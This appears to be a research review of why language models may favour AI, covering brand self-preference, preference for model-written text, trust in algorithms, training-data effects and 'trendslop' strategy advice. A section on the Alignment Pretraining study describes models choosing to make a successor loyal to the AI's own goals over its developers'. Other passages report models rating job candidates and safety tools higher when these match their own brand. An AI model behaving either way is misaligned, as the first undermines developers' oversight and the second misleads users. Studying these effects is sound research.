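A model might overrate AI because it identifies as an AI. Developers usually tell models that they are AI assistants, so Trabelsi and colleagues list this as a possible cause of their results, but they didn't test it. Other researchers have tested whether models favour their own names, model-written text, or algorithms as decision-makers. These preferences are easily confused with a preference for AI as a subject, which would lead a model to rank AI above nursing as a career or to overestimate what AI engineers earn.

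### Preference for a name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used a word-association task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of eight good words (like "love" and "success") and eight bad ones (like "hate" and "failure"). It must put one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would give its own name to good words and the rival's to bad words about half the time.

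On the public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87% to 98% of the time. Lehr and colleagues then repeated the task with GPT-4o through its API, which programmers use to send requests directly to a model. The preference disappeared, with scores of 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

The likely reason is the system prompt, the instructions that a chat website adds before the user's message. ChatGPT's apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and requests through the API don't include that line. Through the API, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't reliably identify themselves. When the researchers asked "Which version of Claude are you?", both answered that they were Claude 2.0, although the question invites that answer.

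This let the researchers assign an identity with a single line in the system prompt. The table shows how often each model's answers favoured its real name.

| Model and rival | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 90% | 12% |

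GPT-4o gave nearly all the positive words to Gemini when the prompt said that it was Gemini. Three of its four preferences reversed and the fourth almost disappeared. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model invented for the study, so it doesn't depend on praise for a famous name in the training data.

The line that assigns an identity also mentions the name, and the mention alone might make the name more attractive to the models. A further control could mention Gemini without assigning it, for example by saying that the user also subscribes to Gemini. The models did tend to match the assigned name with words like "I" and "mine", so they treated the line as being about themselves, but the mention could still have had an effect.

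The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when the prompt said it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when the prompt said it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for chief executives. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under both identities, 62% of the time as ChatGPT and 91% as Gemini.

### Job candidates, software and chatbots

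Word associations don't always carry over to decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs. They therefore wrote three scenarios and asked the models for ratings.

In one, an executive wanted to hire a marketing manager, and the candidate had praised one model and dismissed another. In another, a software firm was considering a security product that ran on one model instead of its competitor. The last involved a hospital that might use a medical chatbot, and the models rated its safety. These are GPT-4o's average ratings when Gemini was the rival:

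| Scenario | Option | Told it was ChatGPT | Told it was Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | Praises GPT | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| | Praises Gemini | 4.98 | 5.12 |
| Security software | Runs on GPT | 5.74 | 5.60 |
| | Runs on Gemini | 5.62 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | Runs on GPT | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| | Runs on Gemini | 4.61 | 5.12 |

In every row, the rating was higher when the option matched the assigned identity. Across both models and all pairings, the matching option received a significantly higher rating in 20 of 24 comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.55 points. One significant result went in the opposite direction: Gemini, correctly identified as Gemini, rated a chatbot running on Claude as safer than one running on Gemini.

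These differences are consistent but much less dramatic than the word-association scores. The word task probably exaggerates the preference, because a model has to choose one name for each word and can't answer that the two are nearly equal. A half-point difference in a safety rating could still matter to a hospital choosing between similar chatbots.

None of this makes AI more prominent as a subject, because the comparison was always with another AI model or its company. Telling GPT-4o that it is Gemini moves praise from one AI product to another. A strong preference for Gemini over GPT would not by itself lead a model to recommend machine learning over geology to a student choosing what to study. The researchers also never told a model that it was human, which would test more directly whether models favour AI because they are AI.

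### Preference for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether models prefer things that other models have described. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same five models then chose between the human and model versions, as if recommending a product, paper or film to a user.

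Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. This keeps the habit from favouring either side, but it can hide part of a real preference. If a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the model-written text 90% of the time, its overall rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what.

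| Items | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

A model might choose GPT-4's advertisement because it is better. Laurito and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the writing models a list of each product's features, taken from the human description. They also asked for abstracts about as long as the originals, because the models' abstracts would otherwise have been two or three times longer.

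The study's main safeguard was to compare the models' choices with people's. The reasoning was that people should also notice if model-written text really was better, so only a preference beyond people's counted as bias. Models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and people preferred them 36% of the time, a difference of 53 percentage points. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, the difference was −1 point, so there was no sign of bias.

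The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, with six for each type of item, and the researchers describe them as preliminary. In the film comparison, the models wrote their summaries from just the title and year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

Even a much larger human sample wouldn't fully show whether models favour AI or just a style of prose. Models often write smooth, well-organised prose, and they may choose such prose whoever wrote it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models recognised who wrote the texts, and suggest analysing the style of the texts to find out what drives their choices. In a direct test, people and models would write in each other's styles, and researchers would label some texts with the correct kind of author and others with the wrong one.

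### Do models prefer their own writing?

If models chose text because they recognised themselves in it, each should favour its own text over other models' text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this in the data from the same experiment, which contain 21,828 valid choices. Because the same five models wrote and chose, it is possible to separate three influences on how often a chooser picks a model's text:

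share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-text premium + noise.

The writer effect is high if every model favours GPT-4's advertisements, and the chooser effect is high if one model favours all model-written text. The own-text premium applies only when a model judges its own text. In this design, it equals the average share for a model's own text minus the average share for other models' text, which for products was 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 points.

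The premium was −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 for films, and 1.9 across all three types of item (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To test whether 1.9 could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of those produced a premium at least as large. Each type of item had five writers, making 15 cases. In four of them, the writer's own model picked its text more often than any other model did, when chance alone would give three.

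The experiment would very probably have detected a premium of five points, but it could have missed a premium of two or three. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the counts are public and others can repeat the calculation.

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. This fits a shared preference for the same kind of prose better than it fits each model favouring its own writing, though the models could also prefer anything that reads as if an AI wrote it.

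Żatuchin also reviews studies of models grading answers, which suggest that both style and identity affect the grades. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced a model's preference for its own by a third to a half. Chae and colleagues (2026) found that just labelling an answer as the model's own changed the answer's score. The labelling result is closer to the case in which a single line in a prompt changed GPT-4o's favourite company.

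A preference for model-written text is also different from a preference for AI as a subject. The films in the experiment all came out before 2013, so a model that chose a GPT-4 summary of one of them was recommending the film. To test both preferences together, researchers could have people and models each describe an AI budgeting app and a paper budget planner. A model would show a preference for the prose if it chose the model-written description regardless of the product, and a preference for AI as a subject if it chose the app regardless of whether a person or a model described it.

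### Trust in algorithms and human experts

Models could also favour AI systems as a group, for example by trusting software more than doctors. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapts two well-known experiments on people, who often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform better.

In mid-2024, researchers asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The gap grew when the researchers replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent". This counts against the idea that models favour their own kind, because the term that best describes a language model received lower trust ratings than the general one.

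In the betting experiment, by contrast, the models favoured the algorithm. Each model saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. The human was better in half the trials, so a model that always bet on the better predictor would choose each equally often. For predicting students' performance, the models chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. For diagnosing heart disease, they chose it 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, with no clear choice in the rest.

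Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regression results imply roughly these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | Human expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

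The smaller 2024 models usually backed the algorithm even after seeing that the expert was far more accurate. In a control test with two algorithms, the 2024 models showed no consistent preference for either, so the human label seems to have mattered. By 2026 the remaining difference was small and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Models appear to have become fairer since 2024 when judged by their bets, but more favourable to algorithms when judged by their trust ratings. The newer models' average ratings for humans and algorithms were nearly equal, and only GPT-5 rated algorithms significantly higher on average. But all six gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would predict.

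Being AI doesn't explain these changes well on its own, since the older models were AI systems too. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable views of AI in recent training text may both have contributed, but their experiments can't confirm either. An effect from more favourable text would fit the trend-following explanation.

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars more than human drivers for the same harm. A general preference for AI agents should have led models to blame the driverless cars less.

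Trusting an algorithm is closer to rating AI highly as a subject than preferring a brand name or writing style is, but it doesn't imply a high rating. A model can bet that software will predict a student's grades better than an admissions officer, but that gives it no reason to tell the student to study AI. The model could even advise people against learning to do a job themselves because it expects software to do it so well.

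### Attitudes to AI as a subject

Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, asked seven language models about AI directly. Their survey had 39 questions about artificial general intelligence, on topics such as excitement, trust, jobs and privacy, with answers from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The models took it on three consecutive days around New Year 2024. They averaged 3.77 overall, with Google's Bard lowest at 3.32 and GPT-4 highest at 4.12.

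People averaged 2.97. The respondents were 134 and 132 people from two university networks in Serbia and 71 from an international community of futurists. Even the futurists averaged 3.09, below the least positive model. But the sample is far from representative, and the models are now very old.

The larger problem is that the survey covered no other technology. If models also rated gene therapy or nuclear fusion 0.8 points more favourably than people did, the gap would reflect general optimism or a habit of giving agreeable answers. Bojić and colleagues suggest that positive articles in the training data and later training by developers may have raised the scores, and that AI companies could steer models towards views that suit their business. None of these explanations requires the model to identify with AI, and the survey didn't vary what the models were told about themselves.

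### Changing the adviser's identity

To test the self-referential explanation properly, researchers would need to change a model's assumed identity and measure how it rates AI as a subject. The advice and salary experiments already have suitable prompts. Trabelsi and colleagues mention an anonymous paper under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, and report its finding that models recommend AI more often when asked for the "best" options or for options "now". They leave the origins of the salary and degree results to future work.

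The advice prompts provide a little evidence on this question. The system message didn't tell the models that they were AI, yet AI still appeared in three-quarters of the five-item lists. By contrast, GPT-4o's preference for its own name disappeared when the prompt didn't give it an identity. However, a model may identify itself as an AI even if it can't identify which one it is. GPT-4o, for example, still identified itself as an AI when it wrongly answered that it was Claude 2.0.

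A better test would tell the model "You are an AI careers adviser" in half the conversations and "You are a human careers adviser" in the other half. The job should be the same in both, because an AI assistant and a human nurse, for example, might also be expected to know different things. The researchers should then check, perhaps with the "I" and "mine" words, that the model has adopted the human identity. They would also need a prompt that mentions AI without telling the model to be one, such as "You are a human careers adviser who shares an office with an AI", in case the word alone makes AI more prominent.

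They should also count how often another technology, such as biotechnology, appears, and subtract any change in its share from the change in AI's share, much as the library planner did with e-books. Career and investment questions would suit this test best, because AI already appears in nearly all the study and startup lists.

The salary test would be more sensitive. Changing a job title to an AI title raised the models' estimates by about 10%, and researchers could measure that increase under each identity. If it were 10% for an AI adviser and 6% for a human one, the AI identity would account for an increase of about 3.8% (1.10 / 1.06 ≈ 1.038). The dispute over which wage the government records contain wouldn't matter, because the true value of an AI title is the same under both identities. The original 495 pairs of jobs gave a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the same pairs should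 detect a difference of about two points.

Researchers could also test base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They would have to rewrite the questions as text for the model to continue, such as "The five most promising careers at present are: 1." If base models put AI first about as often as their post-trained versions do, an assistant identity isn't necessary for the effect.

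A base model can still take on an identity, because it continues a text as its apparent author would, and recent training text includes many conversations with AI assistants. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models openings such as "We are" and found that nearly all the base models favoured the group that the text called "we". An opening that sounds like a technology magazine might therefore lead a model to write more about AI than one that sounds like a nursing journal, so researchers should use several different openings.

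If base models named AI much less often than post-trained ones, the cause would still be uncertain. Post-training gives a model an assistant identity, but it also changes the model's preferences in other ways, as it did with running shoes. Researchers would need to change the post-trained model's identity to find out how much of the increase came from telling it that it is an AI.

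## How much of the training data is about AI, and what it does

A model could also favour AI because of the text it was trained on, whether or not it identifies as an AI. People have written a great deal about AI, much of it enthusiastic. Researchers should be able to test this explanation by removing that text from the training data and seeing whether the model's answers change.

### Measuring the share

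The most useful figure comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who studied in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI affects how models behave. They took a large public collection of web text and removed every document that matched a list of words. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a short stage at the end of pretraining that uses longer and better documents.

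That doesn't mean that 9% of web text is about AI, because the list could also match documents on other subjects. Some of its 685 terms were enough on their own to flag a document, such as "OpenAI", "large language models", "transformer" and "Skynet", the computer villain of the *Terminator* films. Others, such as "AI" and "robot", counted only if a term from a second set, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction", appeared anywhere in the same document. A robot vacuum review that calls stairs dangerous could match, and so could a page about electrical transformers. One flagged document is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a networking course and the guest predicts war with any other species as intelligent as humans.

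Tice and colleagues accepted false hits because they wanted to miss as little as possible. They tested the list on 529 documents they had labelled themselves, 230 of which described misbehaving AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data, so the final 9.30% partly reflects a limit they had chosen. They don't report how much of the flagged text was a false hit. The percentage is also measured in tokens, so a three-hour transcript counts in full even if AI comes up for one minute.

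The list can miss text about AI too. "AI" wasn't enough on its own, so an article that praises AI as a career could stay in the data if it used none of the other terms. That is just the sort of text that might teach a model to recommend AI. (Some of it probably went anyway, because the second set of terms included "goals".) To get from the flagged share to the true one, a researcher would need two more numbers:

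true share = 9.30% × (fraction of flagged text that is about AI) / (fraction of text about AI that the list flags).

If half the flagged text is about AI and the list finds 80% of all text about AI, the true share is 5.8%. If 90% of the flagged text is about AI and the list finds 60% of all text about AI, the true share is 14%.

Phrase counts are more precise but cover much less. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in two pretraining collections (the Pile, from 2020, and the later Dolma) and two sets of post-training data for the OLMo 2 models. The table gives some of the rates per billion tokens.

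| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example answers | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first two are phrases that a chatbot uses about itself. An article about careers in AI would probably contain neither, so their counts don't measure how much of the text is about AI. But the counts do show how different the two kinds of data are, since "as an AI language model" is nearly 10,000 times as common in the example answers as in Dolma.

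Šekrst also counted reports of what chatbots said, such as "the chatbot replied". Their rate rose from 0.36 per billion tokens in the Pile to 0.54 in Dolma. The raw count rose about tenfold, from 138 to 1,415, mostly because Dolma is almost seven times as large.

The number of research papers about AI has grown much faster. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts the papers that five large AI conferences accepted each year. One of them, ICLR, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about 19 times as many in 2025. Research papers are only one kind of training text, though, and a count at AI conferences can't show whether AI grew relative to other subjects. Yearly counts of news articles and web pages that recommend AI would be much more relevant.

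*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That estimate covers text on any subject, so it doesn't measure how much text is about AI. But Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that enthusiasm for AI may reinforce itself as models learn from other models' writing. For example, suppose people name AI in 40% of their career lists and models name it in 60% of theirs. If models write a quarter of all the lists online, 45% of the lists the next model learns from will name AI.

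The same loop would work for anything else that models favour, including Brooks running shoes. It also needs an initial preference, so it could strengthen a preference for AI but not create one.

### From common to first on the list

Whether a model puts AI at the top of a list of careers depends on how often AI appears in text that resembles the question, not just on how much people write about AI overall. Web pages mention football constantly, but models don't recommend it as a career to every student. AI might appear in 5% of all pages but in 60% of articles with a headline like "Top careers right now". A model that continues such a headline will name AI often, and the mode collapse that affects idea lists could then push 60% towards 100%.

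Šekrst's data include a small example of a model favouring the more common phrase. The OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was given six possible words to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have". After pretraining, it gave "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. In Dolma, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings", but the model rated "access" about 740 times as likely as "feelings".

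Training on example answers then brought the two words level, at about 24% each. This training used only 0.65 billion tokens, after four trillion tokens of pretraining, and "access" was still four times as common as "feelings" in the new data. So even with a perfect count of text about AI, we couldn't tell how often a model will recommend AI. This model is very small, and Dolma only approximates its training data, but there is no obvious reason why the link between frequency and preference should be simpler in a large model.

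The wording of a question affects which texts it resembles. *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* found that "best" and "now" raise AI's share, so Trabelsi and colleagues now list the wording of their own prompts as a limitation. Their summary of that paper gives no figures, so it's unclear whether the wording accounts for a few points of AI's 75% share or most of it. The paper's title suggests that it also investigates where models learn to recommend AI, which would make it the most direct evidence on the subject.

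Such a wording effect would fit the trend-following explanation, because people who write about the best careers "right now" tend to write about whatever has changed lately. The effect could be reasonable, since someone who adds "right now" to a question may well want to hear about recent changes, including AI. It would be harder to defend if the user had added those words out of habit and wanted advice that would hold for 30 years.

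Researchers could measure the effect of the wording by asking for "five good careers" as well as "the five best careers right now", and by testing "best" and "right now" separately. They should also track another new subject, such as biotechnology. If AI fell from 61% of career lists to 40% and biotechnology fell by as much, the original wording would have favoured new subjects in general.

### Training models without text about AI

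Counts can't show that text about AI causes anything, which is why Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch. Each of their four main models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They differed only in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read the web text as it was.
- The filtered model read the same text without the flagged documents. Repeats of the remaining text filled the gap.
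- The other two read the unfiltered text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI in 4,174 situations. In one, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. They based 2,671 of the situations on articles and podcasts, and wrote the invented documents to match those situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice.

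| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, presented in both orders, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the content would score 50%. The unfiltered model did only slightly better than that on the article questions. Removing over 9% of the text lowered its score by 14 points, while adding 1% of well-chosen text lowered it by 36 points. The text's content and how closely it matched the questions seem to have mattered more than the amount.

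The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the score by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as the frightening kind, so we can't attribute all 14 points to stories about evil machines. Tice and colleagues add that the filtered model was trained on very little text about AI in high-stakes situations and probably lacked information about some of the reasons for choosing the misaligned option.

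The differences persisted after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. A model trained on the good examples only in a short extra round after midtraining scored 15.2% after post-training, against 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. If opinions about careers work the same way, a small amount of recent, carefully selected text could influence a model about as much as years of older web pages.

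All of this concerns how a model predicts an AI will behave, and doesn't show that training on text about AI makes a model rate AI as more important. A model trained on many stories about trustworthy machines could become much less likely to deceive its developers without becoming more likely to recommend that a student work on AI.

Tice and colleagues have released these models, so researchers could use them to test that too. They could give each model the unfinished list of careers suggested for testing base models. If training on text about AI leads models to add AI to the list, the filtered model should do so less often. That result alone would be hard to interpret, because the filtered model may have learned too little about AI to mention it.

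The two models trained on invented documents would make a better comparison, because they were trained on similar amounts of extra text about AI with opposite messages. If both named AI more often than the unfiltered model did, the amount of text would be the likely cause. If only the model trained on examples of good AI behavior did, the tone would matter. The effect might be small in either case, because the invented documents are about how AI systems act, not jobs.

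### Looking inside the models

In the January version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues examined how language models represent AI internally. A language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to produce similar lists. The researchers used 12 open models to compare the lists for AI and 13 other academic fields with the lists for positive, neutral and negative generic phrases about academic fields. AI was the closest field to all three kinds of phrases.

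They measured closeness by cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, this is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b),

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each list is drawn as an arrow, the result depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

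The measure has two well-known problems with language models. First, the arrows for most texts point in roughly the same direction, in what researchers call a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can get high scores and the differences between fields can be tiny. Second, when each arrow is a list of thousands of numbers, a few arrows are often close to many others. This is called hubness, and the arrow for AI may be one of these hubs.

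A two-dimensional example shows how a hub can rank first every time. Suppose the arrow for a positive phrase lies 30 degrees to one side of the arrow for AI, and the arrow for a negative phrase lies 30 degrees to the other side. Nursing is 40 degrees beyond the positive phrase, and history is 40 degrees beyond the negative one. AI is then the closest field to both phrases, with a similarity of 0.87 compared with 0.77 for the next closest field, just because it is in the middle.

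If models associated AI with quality, AI should have been closer to praise than to criticism, relative to the other fields. AI was the closest field to both, as one would expect of a hub, or of a field that models associate strongly with the general idea of an academic field. Computer science was close behind AI, and so was earth science, which is not a fashionable field.

One way to check for hubness is to include phrases unrelated to academic fields, such as a recipe for soup. If AI scored 0.62 with the academic phrases and 0.60 with the soup recipe, while nursing scored 0.58 and 0.50, nursing would have the stronger specific link to the academic phrases (a difference of 0.08, against 0.02 for AI), despite AI's higher raw score.

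The revised paper drops the probe and uses the estimates of degrees as its third experiment. This is an improvement because the probe didn't measure how often models recommend AI or how highly they value it.

### Pretraining, post-training or the prompt?

Nobody has yet published figures on when in training a preference for AI appears. Researchers have traced other biases to different stages of training, mostly in the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute releases a saved copy from each stage. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that a bias related to applicants' age in hiring grew mainly during training on example answers. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a preference for harmless options stayed flat until the model trained on ranked pairs of answers, then jumped. A sister model went through the same stages without acquiring the preference.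 Its pairs were of reasoning rather than chat replies, so the content of the pairs probably mattered more than the method.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked a broader measure of bias as the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained. Total bias was 17.8% after pretraining, about 36% after training on example answers and about 52% at the end. One component, which the paper calls deep bias, rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end. Most of the deep bias was therefore present before post-training, which the totals alone would not show.

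Parikh's work on brands and other choices is closer to advice. When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller Olmo 3 model gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after training on example answers and 67% after training on pairs of answers. Ketchup fell from 72% to 6% over the same stages. Training on pairs also tended to favour brands that were less obvious choices for the base model, though the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23.

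That finding makes it harder to guess how post-training affects AI's ranking. If AI is already the obvious answer after pretraining, the same pressure toward answers that seem more thoughtful might push it down the list. But the obvious career for a base model to name could be medicine, in which case AI might seem the more thoughtful answer and move up.

The preference could also come from another model. GPT-4o rated the answers in the preference data for Tulu 3, another open model in Parikh's study. Training on those ratings moved Tulu's picks eight points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). This comparison is approximate because Parikh had to get GPT-4o's recommendations from a later release than the one that rated the answers. If a model gives higher ratings to answers that mention AI, models trained on its ratings may end up with the same preference, even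 if no company intended it.

System prompts are the least likely main cause of the results in the advice experiment, because the system message there didn't mention AI. But the chat format alone can lead a model to identify itself as an AI, and that identity could have had some influence on the results. Šekrst found that the finished OLMo 2 model referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of its replies when the text was formatted as a chat, and in 5.2% when it was plain text. The experiment also didn't include the instructions that companies add in their own apps, which could raise or lower AI's prominence.

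Pretraining seems the most likely source of the association between AI and success, because it includes most of the text about careers and investments that a model is trained on. Post-training probably has more influence on whether a model ranks AI first nearly every time or only sometimes. Both judgements rest on evidence about preferences other than the one for AI. The January gap between proprietary and open-weight models doesn't help much to separate the effects of the two stages, because the two groups differ in both pretraining data and post-training.

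Researchers could test directly where the habit of naming AI comes from by running the advice prompts on the copy of Olmo 3 saved from each stage of training. If the base model named AI in 60% of its career lists and the finished model in 65%, most of the habit would come from pretraining. If the figures were 15% and 65%, most of it would come from post-training.

Older models could show whether the base model's share of answers naming AI reflects the recent AI boom. Šekrst's study includes a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset of text written no later than 2020. The OLMo 2 model is about the same size but was trained on more recent text. If OLMo 2 named AI much more often than Pythia, that would support the boom as an explanation. If both named it equally often, the boom would be a poor explanation.

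## Using models for strategy advice

If models favour AI because people write about it so enthusiastically, they should favour other fashionable ideas too. Business strategy is a good place to check, since management writing has always had fashions. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) checked this in a March *Harvard Business Review* article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They use "trendslop" to mean a model's habit of recommending what is fashionable instead of what suits the company.

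### Seven either-or choices

The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between pairs of strategies. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven choices. One was whether a company should offer something distinctive (differentiation) or sell a standard product as cheaply as possible. Another was whether it should use technology to help its workers do their jobs (augmentation) or to automate the work. The others were long-term or short-term goals, collaboration or competition, radical or incremental change, decentralisation or centralisation, and exploring new business or exploiting what the company already has.

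Nearly all the models recommended differentiation, augmentation and long-term thinking. The only noticeable difference was that ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while other models leaned towards exploitation.

Romasanta and colleagues then varied the wording, for example by asking for pros and cons, and the company, from a startup to a conglomerate. Neither kind of variation changed the answers much. A marketing newsletter, Weekly AI Marketing Brief, reports that detailed context shifted the recommendations by about 11%. Rogelberg (2026) reports a total of 15,000 simulations in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, but a social media post quoted in IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports 30,000.

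That figure doesn't show whether the answers moved in the right direction, or far enough. Suppose a model recommends differentiation to a fashion label in 95% of runs and to a cement maker in 84%. The model has responded to the context, but it still gives the cement maker doubtful advice most of the time, because cement customers mostly want the cheapest bag.

When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both options. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the most distinctive and the cheapest can end up without clear priorities.

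### Is the same answer a wrong answer?

The study has no correct answers to compare the advice with, so it can't show how often the advice was bad. Giving every company the same advice isn't necessarily a poor policy. If differentiation is right for 80 companies out of 100, a model that always recommends it will be right for 80. A model that recommends it to a random 80 and the alternative to the rest will be right for only 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), though its answers look more varied. A good adviser would do better than either by identifying the 20 companies that shouldn't differentiate.

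Whether the models failed to fit their advice to the company depends on what information the prompts included. Knowing that a company is a startup isn't enough to decide whether it should compete on price. The University of Duisburg-Essen reports that models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. That would be a clear fault if the prompt described a company with six weeks of cash left.

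Romasanta and colleagues compare a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". To test that comparison, researchers would have to give new MBAs and senior consultants the same choices. The senior consultants might well recommend differentiation nearly every time too.

The article doesn't seem to be based on a full research paper, and no one seems to have published a detailed critique of it. IBTimes UK mentions mixed reactions, including the view that models are useful because they reinforce established business principles.

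### Buzzwords and the case of augmentation

The researchers attribute the results to models learning the connotations of words. Current business writing uses "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration" approvingly, and "commoditisation" and "hierarchy" much less so. This is the trend-following explanation applied to management, and it fits the results fairly well.

Another test would be to rename the options. "Commoditise the product" and "offer the lowest price in the market" can describe the same strategy, but the second sounds better. If models chose the strategy much more often under the second description, they would be responding to the wording. If they still preferred differentiation, they would have a preference about strategy, which could also have come from fashionable articles.

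The models nearly always recommended augmentation, which keeps people in their jobs, over automation. This doesn't fit a simple preference for as much AI as possible, which should have led them to recommend automation. Post-training might also explain the result, since an answer that protects jobs sounds considerate and people may rate it highly.

But the result doesn't show that models are cautious about AI either, because both options use it. A company that gives every employee an AI assistant could spend more on AI than one that automates a single warehouse. None of the seven choices was between AI and something else, such as new machinery or better training, so the study doesn't measure AI prominence.

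Some evidence of trend-following comes from finance, where predictions can be checked against records. In Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green describes asking models to rank shares by expected return. The models relied heavily on past returns, and better prompts reduced this bias only modestly, even though the models could explain it. A model with this bias would have ranked technology shares especially high in July 2026, just before they fell.

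### Existing plans and new ones

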